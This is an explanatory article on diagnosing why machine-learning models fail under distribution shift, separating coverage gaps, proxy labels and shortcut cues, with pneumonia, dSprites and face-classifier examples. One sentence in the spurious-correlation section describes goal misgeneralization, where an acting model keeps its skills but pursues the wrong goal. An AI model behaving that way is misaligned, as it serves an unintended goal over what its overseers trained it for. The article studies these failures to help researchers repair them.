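# Missing training cases, proxy objectives and spurious correlations: how researchers tell the causes of model error apart

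## Three causes of model error and why they look alike

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. To make a program that recognises pneumonia, engineers collect chest X-rays, attach the right answer to each one, and let an algorithm adjust the program until its outputs match the answers. They don't have to write down what pneumonia looks like. This works very well on new cases that resemble the examples but often less well on cases from other sources, and researchers then have to find out why.

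Three explanations for model error are common. The training examples may have left out a kind of case that occurs in use (a coverage gap). The answers in the training data may have recorded something other than what the engineers cared about (a proxy objective). Or the model may have learned a cue that went with the right answer only where the examples were collected (a spurious correlation). Any of these can lower a model's accuracy by the same amount, but they need different repairs. For example, collecting more X-rays does not help a model whose training answers recorded the wrong thing.

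### Training as a choice among rules

A model is a rule f that turns an input x into an output f(x). The training data are pairs of inputs and labels, a label being the answer attached to an example. A loss function puts a number on each mistake, and training searches for the version of the rule with the smallest average loss over the n examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Researchers call this empirical risk minimization. The formula rewards right answers regardless of how the rule arrives at them. As a result, Bell and Wang (2024) explain in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, the function a developer intends is usually too complex to write out, and infinitely many other functions fit any fixed training set perfectly. Training returns one of them, and the developer has limited control over which.

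Developers usually test a trained model on held-out examples, which they set aside from the same source before training. A good score is evidence only about further cases of the same sort. When the cases in use differ from the training cases, researchers call the difference a distribution shift. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and answers (P(x, y) in training ≠ P(x, y) in use). Knowing that a shift has occurred is not enough to tell what changed, since the inputs may have changed, or the relation between inputs and answers, or both.

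### Definitions that an experiment can test

With a **coverage gap**, the target and labels are right, but the training data barely cover some region of inputs that matters in use. Inputs from that region contribute little to the average training loss, so the model's outputs there depend on how it happens to extrapolate. Adding training cases from the region fixes the problem. For example, *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) studies world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will look after an action, and traces three kinds of false prediction to thinly covered situations. It proposes sampling the existing data evenly across tasks first, then collecting new data where that is not enough. New data may still be needed because resampling can only give more weight to cases the dataset already contains.

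With a **proxy objective**, the label or score used in training differs from what the designers want. The objective is at fault if the model's answers would still be wrong with unlimited data from every place of use and a perfect fit to that data. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses the example of courts that want to know who will reoffend but only have records of who was rearrested. A model can predict rearrest well and reoffending badly if the difference between them is not random. More data tends to average out random label errors but not systematic ones. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) derives the distortion that systematic errors cause in linear regression.

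*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) advises reserving the word "proxy" for labels that are a different kind of property from the target. Otherwise every label could be called a proxy, since no measurement is identical to the thing measured. A prescription is a proxy for pneumonia because it doesn't measure the disease, whereas a radiologist's mistaken diagnosis is a measurement of it, though a poor one.

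A **spurious correlation** causes an error when a cue predicts the right answer in training, that relation weakens or reverses in use, and the model relies on the cue. A correlation in the training set is only grounds for suspicion, because the model may ignore the cue. An intervention test checks this directly by changing the cue, holding the rest of the input fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. If it does, the model has learned a shortcut. In a model that acts instead of classifying, a shortcut can take the form of goal misgeneralization, where the model keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal even though it was rewarded for the right one.

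Statisticians call any correlation that is not causal "spurious". Bell and Wang examined 65 works on machine learning and found that they apply looser standards: whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalizes, whether a person would use it, and whether it does harm. The definition above is based on whether a correlation generalizes, because a non-causal cue that held everywhere would not reduce accuracy.

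### One pneumonia classifier, three worlds

Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia classifier that, judged against expert review, scores 90% on its own patients and 70% at a new hospital. Half the patients at each hospital have pneumonia, and half the new hospital's patients are children. Every X-ray has one of two scanner tags in the corner. These numbers are invented, but *Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019), an overview of reliable machine learning, cites a real pneumonia model that did significantly worse at two other hospital networks.

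In World A, the old hospital treated only adults. The model bases its predictions on the lungs and is right for 90% of adults anywhere. It is right for only 50% of children, no better than chance, so the average of the two groups is 70%. The tag has no relation to the disease.

In World B, the old hospital treats adults and children, and sends most suspected pneumonia cases to one scanner. The scanner tag therefore agrees with the disease for 90% of its patients. The visible signs in the lungs are also right for 90%, and the two cues' errors are unrelated. The model bases its predictions on the tag. At the new hospital, which assigns scanners differently, the tag agrees with the disease only 70% of the time, for adults and children alike.

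In World C, the old hospital again treated all ages, but its engineers had no diagnoses to train on, so they used "antibiotics prescribed" as the label. Doctors at both hospitals prescribe antibiotics whenever the film shows a certain haze, so the model predicts prescriptions perfectly at both. Prescriptions match the disease for 90% of patients at the old hospital but only 70% at the new one, where heart failure often produces the same haze. The tag is again irrelevant.

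An engineer can't tell from the two headline scores alone which world this is, but can find out with four tests: comparing accuracy by age group, swapping each film's tag for the other one, scoring the model against the kind of label used in training, and retraining with cases from the new hospital added. The added cases get their labels the same way the old ones did, so in World C those labels are prescriptions. The table splits the retraining test into three versions. It assumes that children's films are as readable as adults' once training includes them, and that training finds the best-scoring rule.

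| Test at the new hospital | World A: no children in training | World B: model follows the tag | World C: prescriptions as labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by age group | Adults 90%, children 50% | 70% in both groups | 70% in both groups |
| Predictions that change when the tag is swapped | None | All | None |
| Accuracy against the training label | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Accuracy after adding a mixed sample of new patients | 90% | 90% | 70% |
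| Accuracy after adding only children, tags related to disease as in the old data | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy after adding only adults whose tags are unrelated to disease | 70% | 90% | 70% |

Adding a mixed sample repairs the classifier equally well in World A and World B, but for different reasons. In World A the sample adds the children missing from the training data, while in World B it adds patients whose tags point to the wrong answer. If the hospital adds as many new films as it had old ones, the tag gives the right answer for 80% of the combined set and the lungs still give it for 90%, so reading the lungs becomes the better rule. A team that stopped there would have a working classifier but would not know what had caused the error, or what data to collect before moving to a third hospital.

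Splitting the sample distinguishes World A from World B. Films of children whose tags are as informative as before fill the gap in World A but give a model in World B no reason to stop using the tag. Films of adults with uninformative tags give the World B model that reason but leave the gap in World A. None of these additions helps in World C, because every added film is labeled with the same wrong target. Having experts relabel the films would help, but that changes the target as well as the data.

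No single test reliably identifies the cause of an error. Suppose that in World B the new hospital's tags agreed with the disease for 90% of adults and 50% of children, perhaps because children go to a separate scanner. Accuracy would then be 90% for adults and 50% for children, as in World A, even with no shortage of children in training. Swapping the tags would reveal the difference. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish stratified evaluations, which compare subgroups, from contrastive evaluations, which alter individual inputs. They recommend contrastive evaluations where averages hide what the model relies on.

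In World C, the haze can be mistaken for a spurious cue because it predicts pneumonia well at one hospital and poorly at the other. Its link to the label never weakened, so an engineer who searched both hospitals' prescription records for an unstable cue would not find one.

A statistical method can do part of this sorting without retraining the model. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a rise in error into three parts: error from harder cases that training included but that are now more frequent, error from a changed relation between inputs and answers, and error from cases that were rare or absent in training. To compare similar cases, they train a second classifier to tell training cases from new ones, and treat those it cannot confidently place as common to both settings. In their running example, a model that predicts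 employment is trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, and its accuracy falls from 70% to 61%.

The method also works on a single chosen feature. It would attribute all 20 lost points to cases absent from training if the engineer applied it to age in World A. With expert diagnoses as the answers, it would attribute all 20 to a changed relation between the feature and the diagnosis for either the tag in World B or the haze in World C. The method can therefore distinguish a lack of children in the training data from the other two faults, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from a wrong label. To do that, the engineer still has to score the model against its training label.

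### Is every spurious correlation a coverage gap?

A sceptic can object that World B is the same as World A. On this view, the model follows the tag because the training data had too few patients whose tags were misleading. With enough of them, the model would have learned to read the lungs instead. A spurious correlation is then just a gap in the data's coverage of unusual combinations.

Missing data can cause a spurious correlation. If the tag had matched the disease for every patient at the old hospital, the data would have included no healthy patients with the "pneumonia" tag, and even careful study of the existing films could not have shown that the tag was unreliable. D'Amour and colleagues describe many shortcut failures as a "lack of positivity", meaning that some combinations of features had no chance of appearing. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) proves that,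 in collections of robot training data, low diversity within each sub-dataset combined with large differences between sub-datasets produces shortcuts.

But models also take shortcuts when the training data includes counterexamples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built a task that should have been trivial. Each input had 300 numbers. One equalled the label, another was a cue ten times larger in scale that matched the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, about 100 of which contradicted the cue, and tested it on data where the cue was right only 10% of the time. The model scored 100% in training and below 40% in the test. It got about 90% of test cases right when the cue matched the label and about 30% when it did not.

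This happens because several rules fit the training data, and ordinary training of a linear model drifts towards the one that separates the classes with the smallest weights. A cue with large values needs only a small weight, so training favours using it, and the model can fit the hundred exceptions by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues then changed the loss, without adding data, to push every example to the same margin, which is how far the output falls on the correct side. They prove that a linear model with equal margins, and fewer inputs than examples, depends only on the perfect feature. Changing the loss could not fix the error in World A, because it can't supply the information about children that the training set lacks.

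A hundred exceptions in a thousand were enough for one loss function but not for another, which an explanation based only on missing data does not predict. A sceptic can fairly reply that a hundred is still rather few and that more would also have helped, and "very rare" has no clear cutoff. For example, in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) attached an artificial colour value to images of handwritten digits. As they strengthened the colour's link to the class in training from none to complete, accuracy on test images with the link reversed fell progressively.

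A larger comparison gave similar results. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets, using separate formal definitions for spurious correlations and for attributes that never appear in training. They then retrained only the final part of the network, which turns internal features into an answer, on a balanced sample. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by an average of 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and fell by 0.4 points on datasets with unseen attributes. One plausible explanation is that the networks with shortcuts had already learned the right features but weighted them badly, while rebalancing cannot help a group with no training examples. The averages are rough because real datasets often mix several kinds of shift, and Yang and colleagues classified each dataset by its dominant one.

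Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) make nearly the same distinction in *OoD-Bench*. They call it diversity shift when a feature occurs in only one of the two settings, and correlation shift when it occurs in both but its link to the label differs. They compared methods for coping with new settings on benchmarks for each kind of shift, and most methods beat ordinary training on no more than one kind.

The errors also affect different people. In World A the model performs as well as before on adults but fails on patients unlike any in its training data. In World B it fails on ordinary adults, including at the old hospital, where the 10% of patients it gets wrong are exactly those with misleading tags. This difference makes the two causes worth distinguishing, even though they overlap. An engineer who finds both faults needs a rule for where to start. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing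 Vision Model Failure* (2026), for example, tests for each separately and corrects coverage first.

### When many rules fit equally well

In World B, the tag and the lungs are each right for 90% of the old hospital's patients, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right for 81% of patients and both are wrong for 1%. They disagree about the remaining 18%, and each is right for half of those. Combining them can therefore achieve at most 81 + 9 = 90%, no better than either cue alone. Following the tag and reading the lungs are equally accurate, and the average loss gives no reason to prefer one.

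D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training setting. Their simplest example is an epidemic model fitted to early case counts. Those counts determine only how fast infections grow, and many pairs of values for the transmission rate and the length of illness give the same growth. Forecasts from two such pairs fit the early data equally well but differ by orders of magnitude at the peak.

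In large networks, something arbitrary often breaks the tie, such as the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on standard test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. In a speech-recognition experiment, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports that word error differed across six seeds by 0.04 points on recordings like those in training and by 8.57 points on a different collection. The seed that did best on the familiar kind of recording did not predict which would do best on the other collection.

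The engineer can therefore also retrain the model with new seeds, changing nothing else. In World C every copy would score 70% at the new hospital, because the best rule for predicting prescriptions is the wrong rule for pneumonia. In World B some copies might use the lungs and score 90%, but only because the tag and the lungs predicted the disease equally well in training. If the tag had agreed with the disease 95% of the time in training, it would have been the better predictor there, and every copy would be expected to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information not in the image, so the ink did improve predictions in training.

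But variation between seeds does not identify the cause. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, and the copies' scores varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. That is closer to a coverage gap than to a shortcut. The variation does show that the training data did not determine the behaviour. It also shows that one trained model is not enough to diagnose a training method, because its failure may be due to an unlucky seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes the same criticism of comparisons between single models in medical imaging.

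### Noise and models that are too simple

Two other problems can look like the three causes. One is noise, meaning that the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. After the repairs in Worlds A and B, the classifier still errs on 10% of patients because the visible signs in their lungs are misleading, and adding more films won't change that. Noise can also differ between groups. If children move during the scan and their films blur, accuracy could be 90% for adults and 50% for children even when children are fully represented in training. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) shows that when groups differ in noise, part of the accuracy gap does not depend on the model or the size of the training set. Reducing that part requires measuring something else, perhaps with a blood test for the pneumonia patients.

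The other is a lack of capacity, meaning the model is too simple to express the correct rule. Saria and Subbaswamy give the example of a linear model used where features interact. Suppose pneumonia looked different in children and adults, and the hospital added children's films to the training set. A model limited to one rule for everyone would get better at reading children's films but worse at reading adults'. It would also do badly on its own training films, unlike a model with only a coverage gap. A larger model trained on the same films should do better.

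In theory, a formula separates these too. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* splits each group's error into noise, bias (the error a type of model makes on average across training samples) and variance (the error due to the particular sample, which tends to be larger for small groups). But the definitions of noise and bias refer to the best possible classifier, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers rarely have that classifier to compare against. They usually have to add the blood test or enlarge the model and see whether the children's score changes.

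## Image classifiers with deliberately planted faults

A diagnosis is easiest to check when the fault is already known, so an experimenter can plant one by choosing the training images, then see whether a diagnostic method finds it. Sarkar (2026) did this in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, using dSprites, a public collection of simple drawings. Each drawing shows a square, an ellipse or a heart in one of 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. The classifier has to name the shape. The other four factors are called nuisance factors because the right answer doesn't depend on them.

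Sarkar's 30,000 training images had two faults. Squares appeared only on one side of the frame, ellipses only in the middle and hearts only on the other side, so horizontal position predicted shape perfectly. All the shapes also appeared in only 5 of the 40 orientations, which left a coverage gap. A small neural network scored 100% on the training images but 49.9% on 5,000 test images in which the factors varied independently. Guessing would score about 33%.

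### How the audit works

The audit uses ideas from the design of experiments, a branch of statistics that plans which combinations of conditions to test. It starts with probe images whose factors vary independently, so that no factor predicts another. Five factors with two settings each, low and high, give 32 combinations, and Sarkar describes a plan that requires only 8 of them. The experiment used 5,000 balanced images, separate from those in the final test.

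The model classifies every probe image, and Sarkar records the loss on each one. An analysis of variance then tests, one factor at a time, whether the loss depends on that factor. For orientation, this means sorting the images into 40 groups and comparing the differences between the groups' average losses with the spread of losses inside each group:

F = [Σ n_g (m_g − m)² / (G − 1)] / [Σ (ℓᵢ − m_g)² / (N − G)]

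Here G is the number of groups and N is the number of images. Group g has n_g images and an average loss of m_g, the average loss over all images is m, and ℓᵢ is the loss on image i. If the factor makes no difference, F is about 1. Because five tests give five chances of a false positive, Sarkar applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.05 and raises the threshold for each larger p-value in turn.

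The diagnosis is based on two tests of these results. The coverage test is positive if the model does worse on values of a factor that were rare or absent in training. The shortcut test is positive if F is significant for a nuisance factor. If the coverage test is positive, the diagnosis is a coverage gap, even if the shortcut test is also positive. If only the shortcut test is positive, the diagnosis is a shortcut.

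| Factor | Planted fault | F before repair | F after repair | Sarkar's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Coverage gap | 45.9 | 20.3 | Coverage gap |
| Horizontal position | Shortcut | 2.1 | 1.0 | Shortcut |
| Scale | None | 5.8 | 26.3 | None given |
| Vertical position | None | 1.5 | 1.5 | None given |

The diagnoses match the planted faults, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. With 5,000 images, an F of 45.9 means orientation accounts for about 27% of the variation in loss. Horizontal position accounts for about 1.3%.

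### False alarms and missed shortcuts

Scale and vertical position were also significant before the repair, although nobody had planted a fault in either. Training included every size and vertical position, so the coverage test should be negative for both. The rule then implies that both are shortcuts, but Sarkar's table gives no diagnosis for either. Applied as written, the rule flags all four nuisance factors, two of them falsely.

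The alarms arise because loss can depend on a factor that the model doesn't use as a cue. Small shapes cover fewer pixels, for example, so a small ellipse is harder to tell from a small square. Sarkar's procedure stops when no "practically significant" factors remain, but it leaves the cutoff to judgment. Scale accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in loss and vertical position for 0.9%, so a cutoff of 1% would have given the right answer here. An engineer who didn't already know the answer would have had no reason to choose that cutoff. Auditing the same network after training on balanced images would give a baseline.

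The audit can also miss a shortcut. Suppose a model used only horizontal position. In the balanced probe set, a third of the shapes at any position are the shape the model predicts there, so its average loss would be the same at every position. F would be about 1, and the shortcut test would be negative even though the model had learned only the shortcut. The loss depends on the combination of shape and position, as it does for any cue tied to the label, and averaging over shapes hides this interaction. Sarkar acknowledges that the method measures only each factor's separate effect and may need extending where factors interact.

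This may be why F for the planted shortcut was only 2.1. That value could reflect a side effect, such as the model being less confident near the boundaries between the three bands, so the fall to 1.0 after the repair is weak evidence that the shortcut had gone. The plan with 8 images would also be unable to separate one factor's effect from the joint effect of two others, because it calculates the settings of two factors from those of the other three. Sliding the same shape across the frame and counting how often the answer changes would test for the shortcut directly and be more convincing.

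Because the rule gives coverage gaps precedence, it can lead an audit to miss a second fault. Suppose squares had appeared only in orientations 0 to 4, ellipses in 5 to 9 and hearts in 10 to 14. Orientation would predict shape perfectly, and orientations 15 to 39 would be missing. The audit would diagnose only the gap, and adding images in the missing orientations would leave the old correlation in place. A second audit might catch it. Sarkar planted the two faults in different factors, so the experiment didn't test the rule when both faults affect the same factor.

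Other experiments give some reason to doubt that coverage should come first. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) planted shortcuts, rare values and missing values, separately and together, and tested 26 methods for handling them. On dSprites and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a shortcut alone lowered accuracy more than rare and missing values combined, and adding rare or missing values to a shortcut hardly lowered it further. A team whose training data has both a shortcut and a coverage gap could therefore fill the gap first and see almost no improvement. These shortcuts were severe, with only 1% of the training images contradicting the cue, and milder ones might rank lower.

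Neither fault Sarkar planted was a proxy objective, because every image was labelled with its true shape. If annotators had labelled every large ellipse a square, the model's loss against the true shapes would depend on size. The rule would then classify the error as a shortcut, even though the model had learned exactly what it was trained to predict. The classification has no category for a wrong label, although Sarkar calls it exhaustive because every factor gets one of four combinations of test results.

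### What the repairs add

Sarkar fine-tuned the classifier on 3,000 new images chosen to match the diagnosis, which raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. Of these images, 2,000 showed shapes in varied orientations, and the other 1,000 formed pairs in which the two images differed only in horizontal position. Sarkar also tried an invariance penalty, a loss term that grows when the network's internal features differ between the two images in a pair. The penalty was meant to teach the model to ignore position, but accuracy with it was lower, at 75.1%.

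The same number of balanced random images did better than either, raising accuracy to 82.4% with plain random sampling and to 85.1% with domain randomization, which deliberately varies the nuisance factors widely. Sarkar treats these scores as reference points because the images came from the full balanced collection. But anyone who can set every factor can also produce balanced data, so the repair didn't need a diagnosis. The 29-point gain doesn't confirm the diagnosis either, because Sarkar added both kinds of image together. Adding each kind separately would have shown how much each fault contributed.

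A second experiment used drawn scenes with three objects, in which the model had to assign every pixel to one of four classes. The score was mean intersection over union, which is the area where prediction and truth overlap, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes. In the 500 training scenes, only the objects' material varied. Lighting direction and intensity, background, camera angle and the overlap of objects were fixed. The model scored 0.948 on balanced scenes. Targeted data raised this score to 0.9995, or to 0.998 with the invariance penalty. Balanced random data raised it to 1.000.

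Sarkar diagnosed the plain background as the main shortcut, with an F of 89.8, and overlapping objects as a coverage gap. The first diagnosis is doubtful because a background that never changes can't predict which pixels belong to which class, so the training data contained no such correlation for the model to learn. The data lacked complex backgrounds just as it lacked overlapping objects, so both are better described as coverage gaps.

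With the penalty, F for the background fell to 9.8, but F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5 and F for lighting intensity from 10.3 to 97.6. F for scale rose similarly in dSprites. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests that a network prevented from using one cue uses the freed capacity for others. Arithmetic may explain part of the rise. F divides by the variation inside each group, which shrinks as a model approaches a perfect score, so a tiny difference between camera angles can produce a huge F. Sarkar did not audit the model trained on the same data without the penalty, which would have shown whether the penalty was responsible.

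### Four kinds of shift

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues had earlier planted faults in dSprites to compare remedies. For *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), they trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets, and found that the best method varied with the dataset and the fault. They describe the faults using the probability that a label y occurs with an attribute a, such as colour, which equals P(y | a) × P(a). A spurious correlation changes P(y | a), while rare or missing values change P(a). They also corrupted some labels at random, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to a proxy objective, though a proxy's errors are systematic.

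Yang and colleagues separate the label's own features from everything else. They treat an input x as a set of core features x_core, such as a shape's outline, plus attributes a, such as its position. Bayes' theorem then splits a prediction into three terms:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

The core term measures how well the outline fits the label, and Yang and colleagues assume that it stays the same between training and use. The attribute term measures whether the position is more common with this label than would be expected from the outline alone. The class term is how common the label is. Suppose a blurred outline fits a square and a heart equally well, and the two are equally common. If 95% of such squares and 5% of such hearts were on the left in training, a blurred shape on the left is 19 times as likely to be a square as a heart.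 This ratio comes entirely from the attribute term and is wrong wherever position and shape are unrelated.

Their four basic shifts distort the attribute and class terms. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, when they rebalanced the training data for either the final classifier or the feature extractor, which is the part of the network before the classifier.

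| Shift | Example with drawn shapes | Balancing the final classifier | Balancing the feature extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Most squares are on the left | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | Few shapes of any kind are tilted | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Class imbalance | Few of the shapes are hearts | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute generalization | No shape is tilted | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The last three rows are all coverage gaps of some kind, but rebalancing the classifier affects them differently. It helps more with rare classes than with spurious correlations, and it doesn't help with rare attributes. An improvement after rebalancing therefore doesn't show that the fault was a shortcut.

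The 20 methods in Yang and colleagues' benchmark gave consistent gains on spurious correlations and class imbalance, little on attribute imbalance and none on missing attributes. On Waterbirds, which combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds, the best method raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0%. On Living17, whose test images show subtypes of animal missing from training, the best result was 33.1%, up from 27.7%. Jeon and colleagues concluded instead that a method that helps with one shift usually helps with others. The two studies used different datasets, and Jeon and colleagues averaged accuracy over balanced test sets, whereas Yang and colleagues measured it on the worst group.

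### Why a model uses a cue it doesn't need

The three-term formula can't explain the dSprites result. In dSprites, a shape's outline fully determines its label, so once the outline is known, the label adds no information about position. The attribute term therefore equals 1, and the ideal predictor does not use position even on the biased training data.

Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks that are easy in the sense that the genuine features always determine the label, their distribution never changes, and the cue is a single number, +1 or −1, that is unrelated to those features within each class. In the simplest version, the genuine feature is also +1 or −1, so the data consist of four distinct points. The classifier with the smallest weights that keeps every example at a margin of at least 1 ignores the cue, even if the cue matches the label 99% of the time. If a classifier does rely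 on the cue in an easy task, there must therefore be some cause besides the cue's correlation with the label.

They identified two causes. The first, which they call geometric skew, comes from the way real examples are spread out. When they fitted classifiers to images of handwritten digits, larger training sets needed larger weights. Let w_all be the smallest weights that classify the whole training set from genuine features alone, and w_min the smallest that do so for the minority of examples that contradict the cue. Because the minority is small, w_min is much smaller than w_all. A classifier can then save on weights by using the cue for the majority and w_min for the exceptions. The weight on the cue, w_cue, obeys

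1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖) ≤ w_cue ≤ ‖w_all‖ / ‖w_min‖ − 1

If w_min is a hundredth the size of w_all, the cue's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the cue then moves the output by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify any example with a margin of 1. If w_min and w_all are nearly equal in size, the upper limit on the cue's weight is close to zero, so the cue has little effect on the output.

The other cause, statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time. At the start, every example affects the weights equally. If a cue is right for a fraction p of the examples, its initial weight update is proportional to p − (1 − p), which is 0.8 when p is 0.9, compared with 1 for a genuine feature of the same scale. Later updates could remove the cue's influence, but they shrink as the examples become well classified. In the four-point task, that influence fades roughly as 1/ln t, where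 t is training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million.

To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with the cue agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. They then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied on the cue more than networks trained on the balanced one. Both sets contained the same distinct images, so neither lacked a case that the other had.

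Another of their experiments shows how easily a shortcut can be mistaken for a coverage gap. They tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal, and then tested on green images only. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They traced the drop to a hidden correlation between the animal and part of the difference between two colour channels, although a shortage of green training images was the obvious explanation.

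*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) questions whether the preference for small weights and large margins is the main cause. Puli and colleagues had removed the shortcut in a linear task by forcing equal margins, but the later paper shows that a shortcut can still dominate a model with controlled margins if examples vary enough within each group. In a simple case, with group averages of length 1 at right angles to one another and a squared-error loss, a group's influence on the trained linear model is π / (σ² + π), where π is the group's share of the training data and σ² is the variance inside the groups. With a variance of 1, a group with 45% of the data has an influence of 0.31 and one with 5% has 0.05. With a variance of 0.001, both are close to 1. Images that follow the cue form the larger groups, so the features they share have more influence on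 the model.

### Do the benchmarks measure spurious correlations?

Researchers usually test remedies for shortcuts on a few datasets, several of which contain planted cues. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds are pictured on water and 95% of landbirds on land. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published scores across such datasets and found that the ranking of methods often depends on the dataset. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts.

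Researchers have proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different remedies should get different scores, and benchmarks of similar difficulty should rank the remedies similarly. To measure difficulty, they train one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups. They then calculate K, the logarithm of how much more probable the second model makes the right answers in the worst group. K should be high when the task is hard because of a spurious correlation. ImageNetBG, a test of image backgrounds, failed all three requirements. MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs built for another purpose, failed the third.

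K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, which suggests that the two datasets contain different faults. This fits the classification by Yang and colleagues, who list rare and missing attributes for NICO++ but no spurious correlation, so there is no reason to expect a remedy for shortcuts to do well there. But a high K isn't specific to spurious correlations, because giving small groups extra weight also helps with attribute and class imbalance. Yang and colleagues list only those two faults for the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, which has a K of 1.35.

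Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land, but the validation images, which researchers use to tune their methods, show each type of bird equally often on land and water. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) points out that tuning on them gives a method information about the test set, which is balanced in the same way. Engineers rarely have a sample that matches the conditions where a model will be used. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably, so their original scores had depended partly on which birds were in the test.

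The planted cues are also unusually simple. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), the cues in Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of coloured digits are easy to describe and change sharply between training and test, which favours existing remedies. On the coloured digits, a model trained in the ordinary way on 500 images scored 69%, while a model that saw them in grey scored 82%. With 2,000 images the scores were 90% and 93%, so more data of the same kind removed most of the apparent shortcut problem.

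Most of these tests also assume that someone has already identified the cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises the usual benchmarks for covering few correlations, in narrow tasks where the researchers know the groups beforehand. Sarkar's audit has the same limit because it can test only factors that the image generator can vary.

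## Face classifiers that erred most on darker-skinned women

Sarkar could check each diagnosis against a planted fault. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial product, because companies rarely publish their training data. The best-known example is gender classifiers, which label a photograph of a face "female" or "male". *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the ones that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered in spring 2017. All three made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. The usual explanation is a coverage gap, meaning that the companies had trained on too few such faces.

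### What the audit could show

Existing test sets were poorly suited to finding the problem. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark. The table shows the percentage of each group that the classifiers got wrong.

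| Classifier (2017) | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Dark skin alone can't explain these figures, since Face++ did as well on darker men as on lighter men. Part of the gap between women and men may come from the classifiers' thresholds. Such a classifier computes a score for each face and labels the face male if the score is above a threshold, so raising the threshold misclassifies fewer women but more men. Customers could not change the thresholds the companies had set. But the same threshold applies to darker and lighter women, so the gap between those two groups needs another explanation.

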